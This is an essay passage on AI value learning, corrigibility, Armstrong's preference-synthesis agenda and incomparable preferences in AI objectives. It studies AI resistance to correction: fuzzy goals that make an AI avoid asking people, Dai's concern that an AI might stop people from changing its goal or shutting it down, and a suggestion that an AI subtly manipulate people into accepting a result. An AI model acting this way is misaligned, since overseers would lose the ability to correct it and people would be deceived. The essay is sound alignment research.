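Alexander's post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, who advocates assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that they make an AI safe to correct. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people can now state to end up far from human values.

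Alexander concluded that they disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is possible in principle, because wrong models can fit all of a person's behaviour. It doesn't show how far from human values a carefully designed system would end up.

Jessica Taylor's essay on corrigibility reached a similar conclusion by considering different assumptions about the person. If the AI can examine the person's brain, it may soon learn enough to need no further observations. If it can only watch, it has a reason to manipulate the person into revealing their values, for instance by arranging trolley problems. Taylor also considered a person who is uncertain about their own utility function and can't learn more about it. The AI then does best by optimising something like a weighted average of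 the candidate utility functions, so it behaves much as if it had a known utility function.

### What fuzziness does to the off switch

Armstrong replied to Taylor that learning never removes fuzziness. But Taylor's case of the person who can't learn more suggests that lasting fuzziness wouldn't keep the robot deferring. The robot deferred because it might learn something from the person, and a person with no settled view has nothing to tell it.

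Suppose the 4 and the −2 are now the plan's values on two moral views that the person has never chosen between, and the AI gives each view half the weight. By the AI's standards the plan is worth 1, and nothing anyone says changes that. If the AI announces the plan and the undecided person stops it half the time, the average result is 0.5, so the AI does better by not asking. Permanent fuzziness can therefore make an AI less willing to accept correction than ordinary uncertainty would.

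*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of assistance games. It argues that being uncertain which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether they have one. If some of the person's values are incommensurable, the true utility function that the AI is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

Armstrong did not claim to have solved this. He told Wei Dai that the proposal was "not a design for corrigible agents" and was closer to designs for low-impact agents, which try to avoid large side effects. He was aiming for an AI that doesn't behave too badly, because it keeps a decent goal among its candidates and doesn't maximise one narrow goal.

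The willingness to be corrected would then have to come from somewhere else. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested that an AI could learn directly that people would rather correct it than have it take their brains apart to find out how they would have corrected it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference in as a separate goal that ranks above the AI's ordinary task, so that success at the task can never compensate for disobedience. It also shows that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent, since an AI that people can always switch off may do harm before they act, and one that does good may still ignore them. A fuzzy goal could serve as the ordinary task in such a design and might reduce the harm done before anyone intervenes.

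### What it costs never to decide

Dai thought that the waste from a permanently fuzzy goal might be a disaster if the AI controlled most of the universe's resources. Dai also expected a conflict if people later made up their minds. Their new values would differ from the AI's mixture, so they would want to shut it down or change its goal, and the AI would have a reason to stop them from reaching that point. Dai concluded that people would need a way to correct or replace the AI, and that their safety would then depend mostly on that.

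Armstrong replied that people could try to work out their values as far as possible and accept the loss from any remaining fuzziness. Maximising the best single candidate could be much worse. For example, if that candidate has a 40 percent chance of being right and is worthless otherwise, maximising it achieves 40 percent of the possible value on average. If value is proportional to resources, a fuzzy goal that is sure to devote half of all resources to the right candidate achieves 50 percent.

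He added that human values probably have diminishing returns to resources, as in the later version of his robot with two squares. If value grows with the square root of resources, half the resources produce 71 percent of the value. The total view in population ethics is an important exception. On that view, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good, so someone who holds it would lose half the value if they had half the resources.

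Armstrong defended this kind of compromise again after he had published his research agenda. He imagined an AI that maximises

q · P + (1 − q) · H,

where P measures how far a person gets what they choose and H measures how much pleasure they feel. The results for q = 0.05 and q = 0.95 would be very different, but Armstrong considered both acceptable. Values of q close to 0 or 1 are dangerous, because the person might end up happy but with no say in anything, or miserable while getting whatever they chose. One reader objected that if P was the correct goal, and giving it only 5 percent of the weight halved how well it was satisfied, the loss would be as bad as a 50 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. Armstrong replied that no particular q is the true one, since people care about both things and have never fixed the balance. He admitted that his account of why 5 percent was far enough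 from the edge was still vague.

The reader's calculation measures loss against a correct goal. If the person's values are really unsettled, no correct goal exists yet, so the AI isn't yet wasting anything by that standard. This weakens the objection about waste, but not the one about people who later decide. Once they settle on P, the AI has been wasting resources by their standard, and it may not let them change course. Armstrong's reply to Dai covered the waste but didn't directly address this conflict.

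### From partial preferences to a utility function

In the same exchange, Armstrong mentioned that he was working on other approaches that might recover people's actual values. One of these became the research agenda of June 2019. In outline, it works like this:

1. Identify the partial preferences in the person's mental models at a particular time, including those that a short hypothetical question would bring out. Record how strong each one is, as a weight.
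2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
3. Put the extended preferences on a common scale, with less weight for those about extreme or unfamiliar situations, and add them up.
4. Let meta-preferences change the weights. "I would like to be more generous" would strengthen generous preferences and weaken selfish ones.
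5. Let preferences about the procedure itself, such as a wish for simplicity, change how the earlier steps combine everything else.

Armstrong expected contradictions between preferences to cause less trouble than one might think, because preferences are rarely completely opposed and a weighted sum of them tends to produce a compromise. His example was an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games.

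Armstrong's main reason for ending with a utility function, even though people don't have one, was stability. An agent that can modify itself is less likely to drift away from a utility function than from a looser set of preferences. He thought that human preferences would probably become fixed before long anyway, and that it was better to construct a stable result deliberately than to let one emerge without direction.

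*Full toy model for preference learning*, one of Armstrong's later posts, applies the procedure to a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot would rather see a rube in the rube bin than on the floor, and would rather see it on the floor than in the blegg bin. It has similar but weaker preferences about bleggs, and it dislikes seeing either kind carried out of the room on the belt. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a spread.

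Combining these preferences gives sensible rewards for the bins but strange ones for the belt. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. The procedure must assign a number to every situation, so it gives the two groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive value, even though the only preference the robot expressed about the belt was a dislike of seeing objects move along it.

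The robot's meta-preferences then correct some of this. One is that only the bins should matter, and it is strong enough to cancel the belt preferences. Another is that rubes and bleggs should count equally, but it is too weak to make their weights equal. For example, if the weights started at 4 for rubes and 2 for bleggs and the meta-preference could move each by 0.5, they would end up at 3.5 and 2.5.

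Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a rube, or use two spare bins for objects in between. Armstrong writes that the best way to extend the robot's preferences to these objects depends on how the learning method generalises, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's meta-preferences. When even stranger objects appear, some of them alive or floating, the robot can press a button to keep them out. A cautious robot that still had its odd belt preferences might press it, in case letting an unfamiliar object leave the room counted as losing a rube. But if its meta-preference has removed those preferences, the robot cares only about the bins, so it can ignore the objects and has no reason to press the button.

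### Synthesis without an original

Armstrong describes this as synthesising preferences, because he does not think a finished utility function already exists. Some moral realists believe a correct one does, but he knew of no theory that explained how to find it, and he thought it would be very dangerous to treat the task as discovery without such a method. The agenda therefore begins from a few choices that he calls arbitrary, such as counting features of mental models as preferences.

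The procedure should remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but it is not meant to produce an ideal morality. If a person is selfish or bigoted, their utility function will reflect that.

One commenter on the agenda argued that people are collections of atoms and have preferences only according to some simplified model of them. On this view, once engineers have chosen the model and the procedure for learning from it, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. The commenter thought the task had always been to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong suggested a milder description, in which people have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

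The milder description is easier to defend, because some preferences are firm enough to test the result. If the procedure produced a utility function that favoured killing everyone, people could see that it had failed without having a complete theory of their values. Armstrong expects strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, to push the result away from disasters, and he hopes that the remaining choices in the procedure won't matter much. But the castle and population ethics have no comparable test, because a wide range of answers would fit everything the person firmly believes.

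### Designers, the person, or nobody

Designers settle some of the fuzziness when they choose how to extrapolate a person's preferences. Under the agenda, they should let the person's own meta-preferences change these choices where possible, and be aware when they are overriding the person. Having designers decide is practical because they can test a rule in advance and correct it if it works badly. But most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences, so designers would often be supplying their own values.

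The person could decide instead, after thinking about it. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of ordinary decisions, people first evaluate their options by several separate values, then work out a trade-off between those values if they can, and only then choose. On this account, people often form a preference in the course of deciding. A robot that waited for the parents to weigh tidiness against the game would give them time to form one.

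Armstrong warned that people who reflect for long enough may drift from one view to another without getting any closer to what they originally wanted, and that many incompatible theories can sound convincing. An AI that chose which arguments to present could also steer the outcome. People may reject the result simply because a machine is telling them what they want. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing the utility function so that they would be more willing to accept it. He also wondered whether an AI should subtly manipulate people into accepting a result that was known to be safe. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and have more reason to rebel.

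One round of reflection also doesn't settle a person's preferences for good. The agenda constructs a utility function from a person's preferences at one time, but many people see moral growth as part of who they are. Armstrong considered leaving some values free to change within limits, though this would be less efficient, and thought the procedure would need to allow for it explicitly. Some such provision is needed to keep the AI from becoming an obstacle to people who change their minds, as Dai feared it would.

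An AI could also leave conflicting values unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the AI's utility function ranks emigration higher, the AI may steer the person towards it before they have formed a view. To avoid this, engineers could give the AI a separate score for each value and a way to recognise when those scores don't determine which option is better.

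In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have objectives that can leave two actions unranked. When people can't say which of two actions is better, existing systems treat this as a sign either that the people don't know or that the actions are about equally good. Eckersley adds that people may be torn between objectives they can't trade off. A partial ordering can represent this because it allows one action to be "incomparable" to another, as well as better, worse or equal.

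Eckersley's main evidence comes from population ethics. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people find unacceptable. On the total view, for instance, any population of very happy people is worse than some much larger one whose lives are barely worth living. On the average view, adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else.

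Mixing the views, as in Armstrong's 45-15-40 example, doesn't avoid the theorem, and Eckersley says soft minimums don't either. A mixture also needs weights for quantities that scale differently with population. If engineers chose weights that made the total and the average equally important for 8 billion people, the total would count a thousand times as much as the average for 8 trillion.

Leaving just one comparison open isn't enough to escape such a conflict. The flat-hunter prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. If the AI drops only the preference for C over E, the other two still imply that E is better than C, so it has to leave at least two of the three comparisons unranked. Eckersley also considers an AI that gives each comparison a probability. Any ranking of the three flats contradicts at least one of the person's preferences, so at least one of them must have a one-third chance or more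 of being contradicted. For a longer circle of n + 1 comparisons, the limit is 1/(n + 1).

One standard objection is that unranked options leave an agent open to a money pump. Suppose it doesn't rank flat C against flat D, or flat D against flat C with a broken boiler. It might swap C for D, then D for C with a broken boiler, ending up worse off than when it started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the agent can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

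Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that gaps in an AI's preferences could make it safer. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for each easy request and 4 for each hard one. If it adds up its points across conversations, it has a reason to persuade people to make easy requests. Under their proposal, the assistant would still prefer doing a task well to doing it badly, but it would not rank a future of easy requests against a future of hard ones, so it would have no reason to influence which requests it gets. The same idea could apply to shutdown and to Dai's case, because an AI that doesn't rank the futures in which people reach different decisions has no reason to influence those decisions. A weighted mixture doesn't have this property, because it ranks every future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

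Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception might include people who want to replace an AI's entire goal, since they could threaten all the objectives in it at once. Eckersley offers no proof that the AI would tolerate them.

If values are left unranked, an AI still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but considers none of them ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of raw preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that these norms can be incommensurable too. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, and may have to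 choose between them.

If the household robot does nothing, it favours one outcome, because the castle stays standing. That may still be the best default, since the parents can clear the floor tomorrow but can't easily rebuild what the child made. This default lets the robot act tonight without treating the parents' question as answered. But somebody has to choose the default, and a family that keeps tripping over blocks might choose a different one.
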